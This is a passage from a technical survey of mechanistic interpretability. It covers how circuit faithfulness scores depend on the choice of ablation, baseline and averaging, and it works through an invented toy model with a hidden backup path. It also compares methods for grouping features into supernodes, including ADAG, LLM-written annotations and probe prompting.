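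Miller and colleagues argue that there is no best ablation, because the ablation helps to define the task. Their clearest case is a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so its mechanism is known. At each position in a text, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are an "x". One edge carries only information about position. Setting that edge to zero destroys the information, so the edge is essential under that ablation. But positions are the same in every text, so patching in the edge's value from another text changes nothing, and the edge is dispensable under that ablation.

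An earlier study had tested three search algorithms on such compiled models. The algorithms used patching, but the list of correct edges was based on ablation to zero, so all three appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used a list based on patching, all three recovered the correct circuit exactly.

The same applies to the Mary and John sentences. Ablation to zero also removes the information that the next word should be a name, so the circuit has to include the mechanism that determines this. Ablation to an average over similar sentences keeps that information, so the circuit only has to include the mechanism that picks the right name. A score of 80% on the first test therefore measures something different from a score of 80% on the second, and one can't be converted into the other.

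The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark deals with this by standardising. Mueller and colleagues agree that the counterfactual input largely defines the task, so they fix the counterfactual inputs for every example and test every circuit by patching from them. They also use a common logit difference and keep a private test set. This makes scores within the benchmark comparable, but it also favours methods that use the same kind of patching to find their circuits. For the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small, gradient scores gave a CMD of 0.03 when computed with counterfactual values, 0.29 with averages, and 0.30 with constants trained to do as little damage as possible. Mueller and colleagues had expected this, because the first version uses the same patching as the test. A circuit found with averages might do better if it were also tested with averages.

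Circuit size also needed a convention. The benchmark counts a component as all of its outgoing edges, so a circuit made of whole components can't be as small as one made of selected edges. This is at least part of why whole-component circuits score badly.

### Denominators

Researchers who use the same ablation can still divide by different quantities. Wang and colleagues divide the circuit's logit difference by the full model's, without subtracting a baseline. Mueller and colleagues subtract the fully ablated model's score from both the circuit's and the full model's before dividing. Khadka uses KL divergence instead, dividing the divergence between the circuit and the full model by the divergence that results from cutting every edge, then subtracting that ratio from one.

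Suppose a model has only two possible outputs and gives the right one a probability of 90%. With everything ablated it gives 10%, and with only the circuit intact it gives 99%. The logit differences are then 2.20, −2.20 and 4.60, and the same circuit gets three scores:

| Ratio | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference without a baseline | 4.60 / 2.20 | 209% |
| Normalised faithfulness | (4.60 + 2.20) / (2.20 + 2.20) | 155% |
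| KL divergence | 1 − 0.14 / 1.76 | 92% |

The circuit far exceeds the model on the first two ratios and comes close to matching it on the third. A KL score can't exceed 100%, because any departure from the model's distribution counts as an error, including overshooting. In a real model the score also covers every other token in the vocabulary, so a circuit can lose points on words unrelated to the question. None of the three ratios is wrong, but two papers that report 92% on one ratio and 155% on another may have found the same circuit.

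### Averages that hide opposite errors

To score a whole dataset, Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences across prompts before dividing, so errors in opposite directions cancel out. If the full model's logit difference is 4 on each of two prompts, and the circuit's is 8 on the first and 0 on the second, the score is 100% even though the circuit doesn't match the model on either prompt.

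Dividing separately for each prompt doesn't help here, since 200% and 0% also average to 100%. It can be worse when the full model's difference is close to zero on some prompt. Suppose the full model's differences are 5 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 4 and 1. Averaging first gives 2.5 / 2.55, or 98%, while dividing first gives 80% and 1,000%, which average to 540%.

Miller and colleagues found both problems in the Mary and John circuit. Dividing first gave substantially higher scores than averaging first, and on a few prompts the score reached tens of thousands of percent. Scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned a range of up to 50 percentage points. Scores also differed consistently depending on whether the recipient's name came first or second in the opening clause. They conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but fails to match it on many individual sentences.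 They suspect that a circuit with such a spread results partly from balancing scores that are too high against scores that are too low.

There is still no standard order for averaging and dividing. Arora and colleagues write the benchmark's faithfulness as an average of ratios, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues write theirs as a ratio of averages. Averaging the size of the error on each prompt, as the proportion explained does, prevents positive and negative errors from cancelling.

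### Scores above 100%

Overshoot is common when some components promote an answer and others suppress it. Suppose the ablated model's logit difference is 0, the promoting components add 5, and the suppressing ones subtract 4, so the full model's difference is 1. A circuit with 3.5 of the promotion and none of the suppression scores 350%, although it leaves out more than half of the combined promotion and suppression.

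*Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (Hanna and Mueller, 2024) reports a score of this kind. Hanna and Mueller studied garden path sentences, which lead the reader towards the wrong grammatical structure. "After the politician signed the bill" seems to need a comma next, but it could continue with "was", in which case the bill is not what the politician signed. "The guitarist knew the song" could end there or continue with "was". They measured the difference between the probabilities of the two continuations in Pythia-70M, a very small model, and kept every feature whose estimated effect on that difference was above a threshold.

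For sentences like the one about the guitarist, this gave a circuit of 155 features with a faithfulness of 0.20, and for sentences like the one about the politician, a circuit of 65 features with a faithfulness of 3.48. Hanna and Mueller treat both scores, the high one as well as the low one, as signs that important features are missing, and say that they have not described the full mechanism. Getting close to 1 would have taken many hundreds of features, and they were labelling every feature by hand. They therefore base their conclusions on individual features, whose roles they tested by strengthening or weakening them and checking which reading the model preferred.

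The benchmark's leaderboard has the same problem on a larger scale. The method of Arora and colleagues ranked first in September 2026 with an average CPR of 5.6, most of which is overshoot.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared their method with circuits that Arora and colleagues had released for the benchmark's twelve combinations of model and task. The released circuits consist of whole components, whereas the leaderboard entry consists of edges. The released circuits had the higher CPR, and most of their lead came from the area above 1. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues subtracted each CMD from 1 and added up the twelve results, they got 9.1 for their own circuits and 1.0 for the released ones.

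That second total is an average of 0.08 per combination. Random edge circuits in the original benchmark averaged roughly 0.28, so if the two kinds of circuit are comparable, the circuits with the higher CPR are further from the model's behaviour than random ones. But their faithfulness rises faster at small sizes, and they do slightly better on CRS. The method seems to be good at finding small sets of components that favour the right answer but poor at reproducing how strongly the model favours it, and neither can be seen from the figure of 5.6.

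### What a percentage has to state

Readers can use a share such as the 87% from Wang and colleagues only if they know the metric, ablation, baseline and dataset behind it. Here, the metric is the logit difference between the two names in the sentence. The ablation sets each head outside the circuit to its average at each position over three-name sentences, with about seven sentences per template. The baseline is zero because the calculation divides by the full model's average difference without subtracting anything. The dataset has fifteen templates with two orders of names. Changing any of these could change the figure, and most did when Miller and colleagues tried.

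The circuit's size belongs beside its score, since the whole model always scores 100%. The score of a random circuit of the same size also belongs there, because it shows whether the particular edges matter or only their number. Khadka ran this check on seven behaviours, and the random circuits scored 0.00 on all of them. When two methods use the same metric and ablation, comparing the sizes of circuits with the same score can be clearer, as Khadka did at a faithfulness of 0.9. A comparison of 108 edges against 290 is easier to interpret than a difference of a few points between circuits of different sizes.

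For attribution graphs, there is no ablation to describe, but the reader needs to know which of the two scores is being reported, whether it applies to the graph before or after pruning, and that it refers to the local replacement model.

Papers most often leave out how much scores vary across prompts. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst cases as well as the average. The average alone may be enough for comparing two search methods over thousands of sentences, but not for explaining why the model gave a particular answer. If scores for single sentences vary by 50 points or more, a diagram of one sentence should include that sentence's score.

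## One small effect reported in all four ways

The example below uses an invented model so that we can easily check exactly what a summary leaves out, which isn't possible with a real model because nobody knows its full mechanism. The invented model has many weak paths that add up, a strong path, a suppressor and a backup. Its output is a single number, such as a logit difference, and the values are chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

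| Part | Adds on the original input | Adds on the counterfactual input |
|---|---|---|
| W, twenty weak paths | 0.1 each, 2.0 in total | 0 |
| P, one strong path | 1.0 | 0 |
| S, a suppressor | −0.5 | 0 |
| B, a backup for P | 0 | 0 |
| Output | 2.5 | 0 |

On the original input, if P supplies less than 1.0, B adds the rest. P normally supplies the full 1.0, so B adds nothing. If P supplied only 0.4, B would add 0.6. On the counterfactual input, B adds nothing, however much P supplies.

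### The two strongest edges

Ranked by absolute size, the edge from P to the output comes first at 1.0 and the edge from S second at 0.5. The twenty weak paths tie for third at 0.1 each. A diagram of the top two edges accounts for a net 0.5, a fifth of the output, and leaves out W, which alone would produce an output of 2.0. A reader of the diagram would think the answer depends only on P's effect slightly outweighing S's opposing effect.

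A cumulative limit does better. The absolute weights add up to 3.5, and a limit of 80% keeps P, S and thirteen of the weak paths. The signed weights of these fifteen edges add up to 1.8, or 72% of the output.

Including S also lowers a short list's score. P alone recovers 40% of the output, while P and S together recover 20%. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* objects to this penalty for finding suppressors. Ranking by signed score avoids this penalty by putting S last, but then a list of P and fifteen weak paths adds up to exactly 2.5 and seems complete, although it omits the suppressor and a quarter of W. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a circuit can appear to recover all of a model's performance in this way, and they call it an unsolved problem. The sign may also be unstable, since *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) reports that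 some edges have positive scores on some examples of a task and negative scores on others.

The edge from P to B can have a nonzero score even though the edge from B to the output scores zero. If a researcher patches only the edge from P to B, B receives P's counterfactual value while the output still receives P's original value. B then adds 1.0, and the output rises to 3.5. Exact patching of every edge would therefore rank this edge equal to P's edge to the output. Methods that need less compute tend to miss it. An attribution graph contains only active features, so it omits B. A plain gradient is unreliable here because B is exactly at the threshold where it starts to respond, and software usually sets the gradient there to zero.

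### Twenty paths in one box

If the weak paths play similar roles, a researcher can draw them as one supernode, W, with an edge of 2.0 to the output. The diagram then has three boxes, W at 2.0, P at 1.0 and S at −0.5, which account for the whole output. It also shows that W contributes twice as much as P, which might otherwise look like the main cause.

The result depends on which features go in which box. Suppose S responds to the same word as the weak paths, and the researcher groups features by their labels. S and the weak paths then share a box with a combined effect of 1.5. P is still 1.0 and the total is still 2.5, but S's opposing effect is no longer visible.

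Steering the combined box would not reveal the mistake. Setting it to zero lowers the output by 1.5, and multiplying it by −1 lowers the output by 3.0. The results would be the same if every member promoted the answer and their effects added up to 1.5. Ameisen and colleagues prefer to group members that act in the same direction, which would keep S out, but only if someone checks the sign of each member. They acknowledge that grouping by hand probably loses information.

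B has no box in the diagram because it is inactive. If the researcher sets the P box to zero and B is free to respond, the output stays at 2.5 and no other box changes, so P looks irrelevant despite its edge of 1.0. The steering procedure of Ameisen and colleagues can give the opposite result. If B is in one of the layers whose MLP outputs they hold fixed, it cannot respond, and the output falls to 1.5. Because they report the largest effect, they would publish the fall of 1.0, which would correctly confirm P's contribution but give no sign of a backup.

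### Sets of paths and the shares they explain

Path patching on five sets of paths gives the outputs below. The plain ratio is the output divided by 2.5. The proportion explained, from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, is 100% minus the error as a percentage of 2.5.

| Paths kept on the original input | Output | Plain ratio | Proportion explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 2.0 | 80% | 80% |
| W and P | 3.0 | 120% | 80% |
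| W, P and S | 2.5 | 100% | 100% |
| W, S and the direct path into B | 2.5 | 100% | 100% |
| Everything except the path through P into B | 3.5 | 140% | 60% |

The proportion explained is 80% both for W alone and for W and P together, because one output is 0.5 too low and the other is 0.5 too high. A reader who saw only these scores might conclude that P contributes nothing. The plain ratio distinguishes the two cases, and a ratio of 120% at least suggests that a suppressor is missing.

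The set of W, P and S scores 100% on both measures even though it omits B. It leaves out two paths through B, one directly from the input and one through P. With the counterfactual input on both paths, B adds nothing, just as in the normal run. The last row of the table shows the case with the original input on the direct path and the counterfactual input on the path through P, where B adds 1.0 and the output is too high. Because the two paths cancel when a hypothesis leaves out both, a researcher with no reason to suspect B would miss both.

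The fourth row, which replaces P with B, also scores 100%, so the perfect score for W, P and S does not show that P is necessary. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes the same point about patching in general.

Chen and colleagues give a general reason why a search that rewards both faithfulness and small size tends to keep only one of P and B. In their terms, P and B form an OR gate, since either can supply the 1.0. They prove that the smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness contains every edge of the AND and ADDER gates but only one edge of each OR gate. By contrast, the smallest circuit whose removal does the most damage contains every edge of the OR and ADDER gates but only one edge of each AND gate.

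### Removing parts of the model

In this example, removing a part sets its contribution to zero. B is free to respond unless it is one of the parts removed.

| Parts removed | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| One weak path | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| All of W | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| S | 3.0 | −0.5 |
| P | 2.5 | 0 |
| B | 2.5 | 0 |
| P and B | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| W, P and S | 1.0 | 1.5 |

A ranking based on removing one part at a time would put S first, the weak paths next, and P last alongside B. The attribution ranking put P first. Both rankings are accurate. P supplies 1.0 of the output in the normal run, but removing P does not change the output, because B replaces it.

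The last row shows B's contribution, which the perfect score did not reflect. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measure a circuit's necessity with a score called "kill", which is the loss from removing the circuit divided by the loss from removing every candidate component. For W, P and S it is 1.5 / 2.5, or 60%, because B supplies 1.0 once P is removed. Adding B to the circuit raises the score to 100%.

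The same paper describes a way to recover P's effect without knowing that B is its backup. While removing P, the researchers hold some later components, called witnesses, at their values from the original run. If B is a witness, it stays at zero and removing P causes a drop of 1.0. In the example of Suzy and Billy, this is like assuming that Billy's rock never hits, so the bottle survives if Suzy doesn't throw.

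Another way is to measure the interaction between two parts, which is the loss from removing both minus the losses from removing each alone. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula as the simplest case of a more general one. For P and B, it gives 1.0 − 0 − 0 = 1.0. For two weak paths, it gives 0.2 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0, because their effects add. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that even the measured effect of patching a single component includes its interactions with others. With P and B, removing P takes away 1.0 and B's response adds 1.0, and the experiment measures only their sum, 0.

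It is also unsafe to use the separate links in the chain to infer the effect of removing P. Removing P activates B, which keeps the output at 2.5, but the output would also have been 2.5 with P in place. Mueller illustrates this with a hiker who sees a boulder rolling down a mountain, ducks and survives. The boulder made the hiker duck, and ducking saved the hiker's life, but the boulder did not save the hiker's life.

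Copying P's original output into the counterfactual run raises the model's output to 1.0. Copying B's original output changes nothing because that output was zero, so copying outputs cannot find a backup that was inactive in the original run. To reveal B's effect, a researcher would have to give B the original input while leaving P at its counterfactual value, and B would then add 1.0.

### Invented numbers and general results

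W is the largest contributor only because there are twenty weak paths. With five weak paths, W would add 0.5, the output would be 1.0, and the two strongest edges would account for half of the output. The diagram of those two edges would look the same in both cases.

The tie at 80% is also a coincidence, because it occurs only when S is exactly half the size of P. If S were −0.3, the output would be 2.7, and the proportion explained would be 74% for W and 89% for W and P. But any measure that ignores the direction of an error can give the same score to a set that falls short and a set that overshoots.

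Removing P has no effect because B compensates perfectly. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which backups compensated for about 70% of the loss. With that figure, removing P would have an effect of 0.3, which would rank P above any weak path but understate its contribution by 70%. Removing B alone would still have no effect.

The effects of the weak paths also add up exactly in this example, so the effect shown for box W is the sum of its members' effects. In a real model, removing all twenty together might have an effect larger or smaller than 2.0.

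B contributes nothing on this input only because P supplies the full 1.0. On a prompt where P supplied 0.6, B would add 0.4 and rank above every weak path. Studying several prompts can therefore reveal a backup that is inactive on one of them.

As long as B is silent, though, it stays invisible whatever the other numbers are. B and a part that never does anything both add zero to the output and have the same gradient at their output, and removing either one alone changes nothing. Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can match an irrelevant part on all three measurements. When it does, no score calculated from those measurements can distinguish the two, however accurate they are.

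A complete description of the invented model would have 24 items: the twenty weak paths, P, S, B and the link from P to B. The summaries are much shorter, and all of them omit B.

| Form of report | What the reader sees | Items to hold in mind | What it conceals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two strongest edges | P adds 1.0, S subtracts 0.5 | 2 | The 2.0 from W, and B |
| Supernodes, with S separate | W adds 2.0, P adds 1.0, S subtracts 0.5 | 3 | Differences among the twenty weak paths, and B |
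| Supernodes, with S grouped into W | One box adds 1.5, P adds 1.0 | 2 | The suppression by S, and B |
| Set of paths | W, P and S together reproduce 2.5 | 4 (three names and a score) | How much each part contributes, and B |
| Share explained alone | 100% | 1, plus the conditions of the test | Which parts produce the effect, and B |

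## Whether a group of features acts as one unit

In the invented model, the table gives the effect of every part, so we can see that the suppressor S doesn't belong in a box with the twenty weak paths. Researchers who study a real model have to group features into boxes without such a table, so a box may stand for something the model uses as a whole, or only for a label its features happen to share.

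Calling a group of features one unit can mean that its members share a topic, or that changing them all together changes the answer as the label predicts. It can also make the much stronger claim that every member does the same job and could replace another. The four "Analytics" features in the acronym example respond to the same word and jointly help produce "DAG", but the published experiments don't show whether any of them could replace the rest.

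### Objections to grouping by hand

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that grouping features into boxes is "inherently somewhat subjective". They choose the grouping criterion to suit the claim a diagram has to support, so two careful researchers could draw different boxes from the same graph. Groups are also hard to follow from one prompt to another. No feature for saying "during" was active on all twelve of the prompts mentioned earlier, so two diagrams could each have a "say 'during'" box with different members.

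Labels are another source of error. Researchers usually label a feature by reading passages on which it is strongly active. For addition, Ameisen and colleagues could check these labels against plots of every sum. They had mistaken the "6 and 9" lookup feature for a feature of the sum, and they had trouble distinguishing features that estimate size at different scales. They also couldn't always tell whether a feature responded only to certain numbers or just seemed to because those numbers were common in the text. They expect labels to be worse for refusals, where a model may have dozens of slightly different features and nobody can make such a plot.

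A wrong label can hide a step in the computation. The lookup feature that detects a 6 and a 9 helps to activate the feature for sums ending in 5. If someone labelled both features "ends in 5" and put them in one box, the diagram would lose the edge between them, which is where the addition happens. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this is common in ordinary language, where boxes such as "harmful request" or "unknown entity" probably combine features that do different jobs at different depths.

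Text examples also tend to show too little of the context. *ADAG* randomly sampled neurons from every layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and traced their activation back to the tokens that caused it. The eight preceding tokens explained the activation well only in the first three layers. In later layers, a short passage with the active word highlighted can easily omit what the neuron responds to.

### Grouping by causes and effects

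Nobody had to define a good group while people grouped features by hand. *ADAG*, published in April 2026, proposes three criteria: members of a group should play similar roles, groups should not differ too much in size, and no group should mix features that push the output in opposite directions. The method groups MLP neurons instead of transcoder features, but it could group either.

For each prompt, the program describes a neuron with two lists of numbers. One gives the part of the neuron's activation that comes from each token of the prompt. The other gives the amount the neuron adds to the logit of each of the five most likely next tokens. For any two neurons, let a be the cosine similarity of their input lists and c the cosine similarity of their output lists, with negative values set to zero. Their similarity on that prompt is the harmonic mean

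s = 2ac / (a + c)

The program averages s over the prompts on which both neurons appear. It then divides the neurons into groups by spectral clustering, which looks for tightly connected parts of a network. The researchers choose the number of groups.

Suppose two neurons read almost the same tokens, so a is 0.9. If their outputs are also fairly similar, with c at 0.6, then s is 0.72, close to the plain average of 0.75. If instead one neuron mostly raises the scores that the other lowers, the cosine similarity of their outputs might be −0.3. The plain average is still 0.30, but s is zero because a negative similarity counts as zero.

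The researchers compared this score with simpler methods on questions about the capitals of US states. They counted how many pairs of neurons in the same group had opposite effects on the output:

| Method | Opposing pairs, 16 groups | Opposing pairs, 64 groups |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonic mean | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Plain average, negative results set to zero | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| K-means on the joined lists | 14.4% | 10.3% |
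| Ward clustering on the joined lists | 14.6% | 12.4% |
| Spectral clustering on the joined lists | 20.2% | 22.5% |

The gap between 0.1% and 14% to 20% overstates the harmonic mean's advantage, because the simple methods in the last three rows barely divided the neurons. The paper also reports how uneven the group sizes are, as their standard deviation divided by their mean. With 16 groups, this ratio is at most about 3.9, when one group contains every neuron. Spectral clustering on the joined lists scored 3.81, so its 20.2% is roughly the sign-mixing rate among all pairs of neurons in the circuit. The plain average is a better comparison, because its groups were about as even in size as the harmonic mean's. Sign mixing was 1.3% with the plain average and 0.1% with the harmonic mean.

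The score alone doesn't prevent mixing. When the researchers left out a normalisation step in the clustering, the harmonic mean produced very uneven groups, and 11.7% of pairs were opposed at 64 groups. The count also leaves out partial disagreement, because a pair is opposed only if the two neurons disagree on every output token, so two neurons that disagree on four of five tokens don't count.

The groups are also not sharply separated. The silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1, measures how much closer members are to their own group than to the nearest other group. It was 0.07 for 16 groups and 0.19 for 64, so many neurons fit a neighbouring group almost as well as their own.

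The researchers then set whole groups to zero. On the question about Dallas, the model gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Removing a group labelled "capital city first token" changes the answer to "Texas". Removing "Dallas Texas" lowers "Austin" to 52.7% and raises "Oklahoma" to 22.1%, and removing a group labelled as suppressing southern capitals raises "Austin" to 98.4%. These changes fit the labels, but for 22 of the 25 groups in the published list for this prompt, removing the group leaves "Austin" at 94% or more.

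The 22 groups may still affect the output, because a probability near 100% barely changes when the logits change moderately. Removing one group, labelled "not[direct capital answers]", lowers the probability of "Austin" by only about one percentage point. On a prompt where the right answer is "Atlanta" but the model prefers "Georgia", removing the same group leaves "Atlanta" at 16%, compared with about 34% when any of several other groups is removed.

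The labels did worse in a second experiment, on a prompt that sometimes gets the model to give dangerous advice about pills. Without intervention, 28% of responses gave such advice. Removing a group labelled "pills safety redirect" raised this to 88%, removing "medication safety deflection" lowered it to 0%, and removing "unsafe pill advice framing" raised it to 56%. All three groups have a joint effect on the model's behaviour, but only the first changed it in the direction its label suggests. This may be because the program averages the lists of all members before it writes a label, so the label describes a typical member rather than the effect of removing all the members together.

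### Grouping by written descriptions

A simpler approach is to have a language model group the features by their descriptions. In *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu used OpenAI's GPT-5 mini for every step. It first describes each feature in an attribution graph of Gemma-2-2B from five text examples and the tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses. It then sorts the fifty most influential features into named groups, assigns the rest in batches, and merges or drops groups at the end. The instructions require separate groups for features that represent a concept, features that promote the word for it, and features that suppress that word. GPT-5 mini isn't given a feature's layer, its position in the prompt or its edges, so features at different depths can easily end up in the same group.

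The researchers compared these groups with human-made ones on 15 graphs that people had already annotated. In one test, a language model reads a group's description and must pick the group's one member from ten feature descriptions. In the other, it must pick the five text passages out of ten that activate members of the group.

| Groups | Finding the member | Finding the passages | Features per group |
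|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% | 4.9 |
| Automatic, 50 most influential features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 4.0 |
| Automatic, 100 most influential features | 83.1% | 82.1% | 7.1 |
| Automatic, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 26.4 |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% | not reported |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% | not applicable |

The automatic groups are clearly coherent, but the first test favours them because it measures how well feature descriptions match, and the program sorted the features by those same descriptions. A person who grouped features by their edges would score lower even if those groups were closer to the mechanism. The jump to 93.4% is probably also due to easier wrong options. These come from features outside every group, and once the program has sorted the whole graph, few closely related features are left outside. On the passages, where descriptions matter less, human and automatic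 groups score nearly the same.

The method also found groups that correspond to a known step. For 100 prompts such as "The capital of the country containing Toronto is", it produced a group for the unstated country or state in 97 cases. In two other cases the features were present but the program hadn't grouped them, and in one the pruned graph contained no such features. Setting these groups to zero lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling them raised it, whether or not the model's original answer was right.

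But whether such a group appears can depend on the units used. When the researchers used MLP neurons on the same prompts, the program put only 21.6% of them into groups, compared with 60.2% of the transcoder features. On the prompt about the capital of the state containing Burlington, the transcoder graph has a Vermont group and the neuron graph has none. The model does the same computation in both cases, so the difference comes from the choice of units or the descriptions.

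The arithmetic prompts show most clearly that a coherent group may explain little. The program produced 1,885 groups for about 200 addition prompts. Another language model judged that 65% of the labels named surface tokens, such as digits or the plus sign, and 29% named the promotion of a number. Only 12 labels named an arithmetic mechanism. Yet in a sample of 20 graphs, the groups scored 87% on the test of finding the member, higher than the human groups had scored on other prompts. The researchers conclude that these scores measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it reveals structure. They compare the groups with the routes for the last digit and the approximate size that others found in Claude models, so some of the difference could be due to Gemma, though labels like "digit tokens" would not explain any method of addition.

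### Grouping by responses to test prompts

In November 2025 Birardi published probe prompting, a method that observes features on prompts written for the purpose instead of relying on passages from a large text collection. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) presents a revised version and a much larger test.

For the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, a language model writes five similar test prompts, such as "A state in the United States is Texas". One feature is active on "is" in the original prompt. On the test prompts it is also active on "the" and "as", and by far most strongly on "the" just before "capital city", so the program labels it as promoting "capital" rather than detecting "is". But it is also active on "is" just before "Austin", so it may promote the names of capitals too.

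Fixed thresholds assign each feature one of four roles: detecting a single word, detecting several words for one concept, being active diffusely across a prompt, or promoting a word that comes next. Features with the same role and name form a group. The analyst's judgement still shapes the rules, but not individual assignments. Changing any of the main thresholds by 10% moved at most 1.5% of features to another role, so the assignments are stable. But when Birardi and Paulo ran clustering programs on the same measurements, the programs selected between 8 and 13 classes rather than four.

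They test causation by swapping one entity for another, as in the earlier example of replacing Texas with California. They suppress the groups for one entity, amplify those for another, and check whether the model gives the second entity's answer. They ran 44,596 interventions, including controls, on four kinds of question. The random control uses the same number of features from the same layers, but from outside the relevant groups. The influence control uses the highest-ranked features in each graph, adding them until their total influence matches that of the labelled groups.

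The labelled groups had an advantage in the main comparison. Each swap involves groups for three things, such as the city, the state and the capital, and the researchers counted a success if any of the seven possible combinations worked. The influence control had only one combination. A fairer comparison uses all three labelled groups together, with the same search for a suitable strength:

| Question | Pairs | Best of seven combinations | All three groups together | Matched influence | Random |
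|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of US states | 2,450 | 72.8% | 43.1% | 4.2% | 0.7% |
| Authors of books | 90 | 77.8% | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0.0% |
| Founders of companies | 132 | 41.7% | 25.8% | 1.1% | 7.6% |
| First names of painters | 90 | 18.9% | 11.1% | 7.1% | 1.1% |

The labelled groups still do much better on capitals and founders, and somewhat better on authors. The result for painters is inconclusive, because the influence control covered only 56 pairs and the difference there wasn't statistically significant. (For founders, an appendix gives the labelled groups 50.0% instead of 41.7%. The counts behind that figure fit 90 pairs, so it probably describes a subset.)

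This is good evidence that the groups carry the information their labels name, since disturbing the model is not enough to redirect it to one particular answer. Suppression alone would have been poor evidence, because random sets removed the original answer more often than labelled groups did. For authors, it disappeared in 88% of the random swaps and 64% of the labelled ones, and the difference was in the same direction for founders and painters. Amplifying random features must have caused some of that damage, along with suppressing them, but the result shows that a fall in the right answer needs to be compared with a random control. *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* reports no random control for its interventions, so its finding that doubling a group raises the right answer is more informative than the fall after removal.

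Failed swaps can also show that a group is mislabeled. When Birardi and Paulo tried to make the model output "Topeka", the capital of Kansas, it output "Hutchinson", another Kansas city. The features in the Kansas group seem to represent Kansas cities in general. In a swap from Windows to the Oculus headset, amplifying the "company" group promoted "Rift", a product name, over the founder's name. Both groups would probably have passed a coherence test.

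The same feature can also belong to different groups on different prompts. The graphs for Dallas and for Oakland, California, share 148 grouped features, and the program put 119 of them in the same group both times. Of the other 29, 15 moved from "say Austin" to "say Sacramento". Such features can't be specific to Austin, and presumably help to name capitals or cities in general. "Say Austin" is then a fair description of their effect on the Dallas prompt but a misleading name for what the model has learned. Across all pairs of US states, 77% of shared features kept their group, compared with 48% for books, where unreliable matching of literary names probably explains some of the changes.

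### What happens inside a group

All of these tests treat the group as a whole. They can show that one label fits its members, or that changing all of them has a predictable effect, but not how the effect is divided among them. Suppose a group has four members, and removing all of them lowers the logit difference by 2.0. Several arrangements would give that result:

| Loss from removing each member alone | How the group works |
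|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | The members add up, each supplying a quarter |
| 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | The others make up for the loss of any one |
| 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 | The group works only when it is complete |
| 1.9, 0.04, 0.03, 0.03 | One member does nearly all the work |
| 1.5, 1.5, −0.5, −0.5 | Two members promote the answer and two suppress it |

A diagram would show the same box in every case. "Acts as one unit" fits the third row best. The second row is a case of redundancy, which the box doesn't show.

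Birardi and Paulo give some indirect evidence about the features within a group. They compared hand-annotated groups from the Dallas graph with automatic ones, using each to make the model answer "Austin" on prompts about the other 49 states. The hand-made groups worked for 38 states with an average of 4 amplified features at a time, and the automatic groups worked for 40 with an average of 96.5. Most features in the automatic groups therefore seem unnecessary for this swap, at least when someone has chosen the right few. They may be redundant or contribute little.

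Another experiment suggests the opposite. The researchers amplified 67 features from the relevant groups to make the model name Facebook's founder instead of another company's, and this worked for some of the companies. Amplifying only the one, three, five or ten most influential features never worked at any of the four strengths they tried. The 67 features are evidently not interchangeable copies, because if they were, amplifying the top ten more strongly should have been enough. But a different ten might have worked, and the researchers didn't test any other set of ten.

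A direct test would remove each member alone, add up the losses, and compare that total with the loss from removing all the members together. Hanna and colleagues made this kind of comparison for ten neurons in GPT-2 small. Doing the same for the 458 features that probe prompting grouped in the Dallas graph would take 458 interventions, few compared with the 44,596 already run. The losses should be measured as changes in a logit difference. If the two totals differ, removing pairs would show which members compensate for each other and which work only together.

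Even if the losses are additive, the features in a group may not do the same job, since two features can raise the same answer by different routes. To test this, researchers could remove all the features but one, amplify the remaining one until the answer recovers, and check whether the later groups also return to their normal activity. In the Facebook case, testing random subsets of ten, twenty and forty features would show whether success depends on the number of features or on particular ones. Splitting a group by layer and steering each part separately would test the objection about depth. If the early part affects the output only by activating the late part, the box contains two steps of the computation and should be split in two.

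### Groups that the dictionary makes itself

Some grouping needs no labels or clustering, because a cross-layer transcoder can use a single feature to represent a signal that the model repeats in many layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", this collapses the chain of Copenhagen features described earlier and shortens the average path from 3.7 steps to 2.3. Ameisen and colleagues point out that it also makes tracing more reliable, because if a per-layer dictionary lacks the feature for one link in such a chain, nobody can trace the chain back past that link.

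The disadvantage is that the chain may have been part of the mechanism. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activate a feature for Denmark, the right answer. Copenhagen and Denmark features then keep activating each other through the following layers, so the developing answer also strengthens the signal it came from. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this feedback, and suggests instead that the model recognises Copenhagen once and derives Denmark from it.

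A reader who doubts a hand-drawn supernode can inspect its members and their edges, but a cross-layer feature has no members, and steering it changes its contribution to several layers at once. The reader therefore can't tell from the graph that a loop might be missing.

Nobody has established which graph is closer to the model in this case. Ameisen and colleagues compared how well replacement models of both kinds predict the original model's response to small disturbances. Both kinds predicted the direction of the changes about equally well. The per-layer version had smaller errors one layer after the disturbance, but in the largest dictionaries its errors grew slightly faster over later layers. These results are averages over many disturbances, so they don't settle what happens with Copenhagen, but an experiment on the original model could. If suppressing the Denmark signal in a middle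 layer also weakens the Copenhagen signal in later layers, the reinforcement is real and the cross-layer feature has reduced two interacting processes to separate, one-way steps. If the Copenhagen signal stays the same, the shorter graph has left out only repetition.

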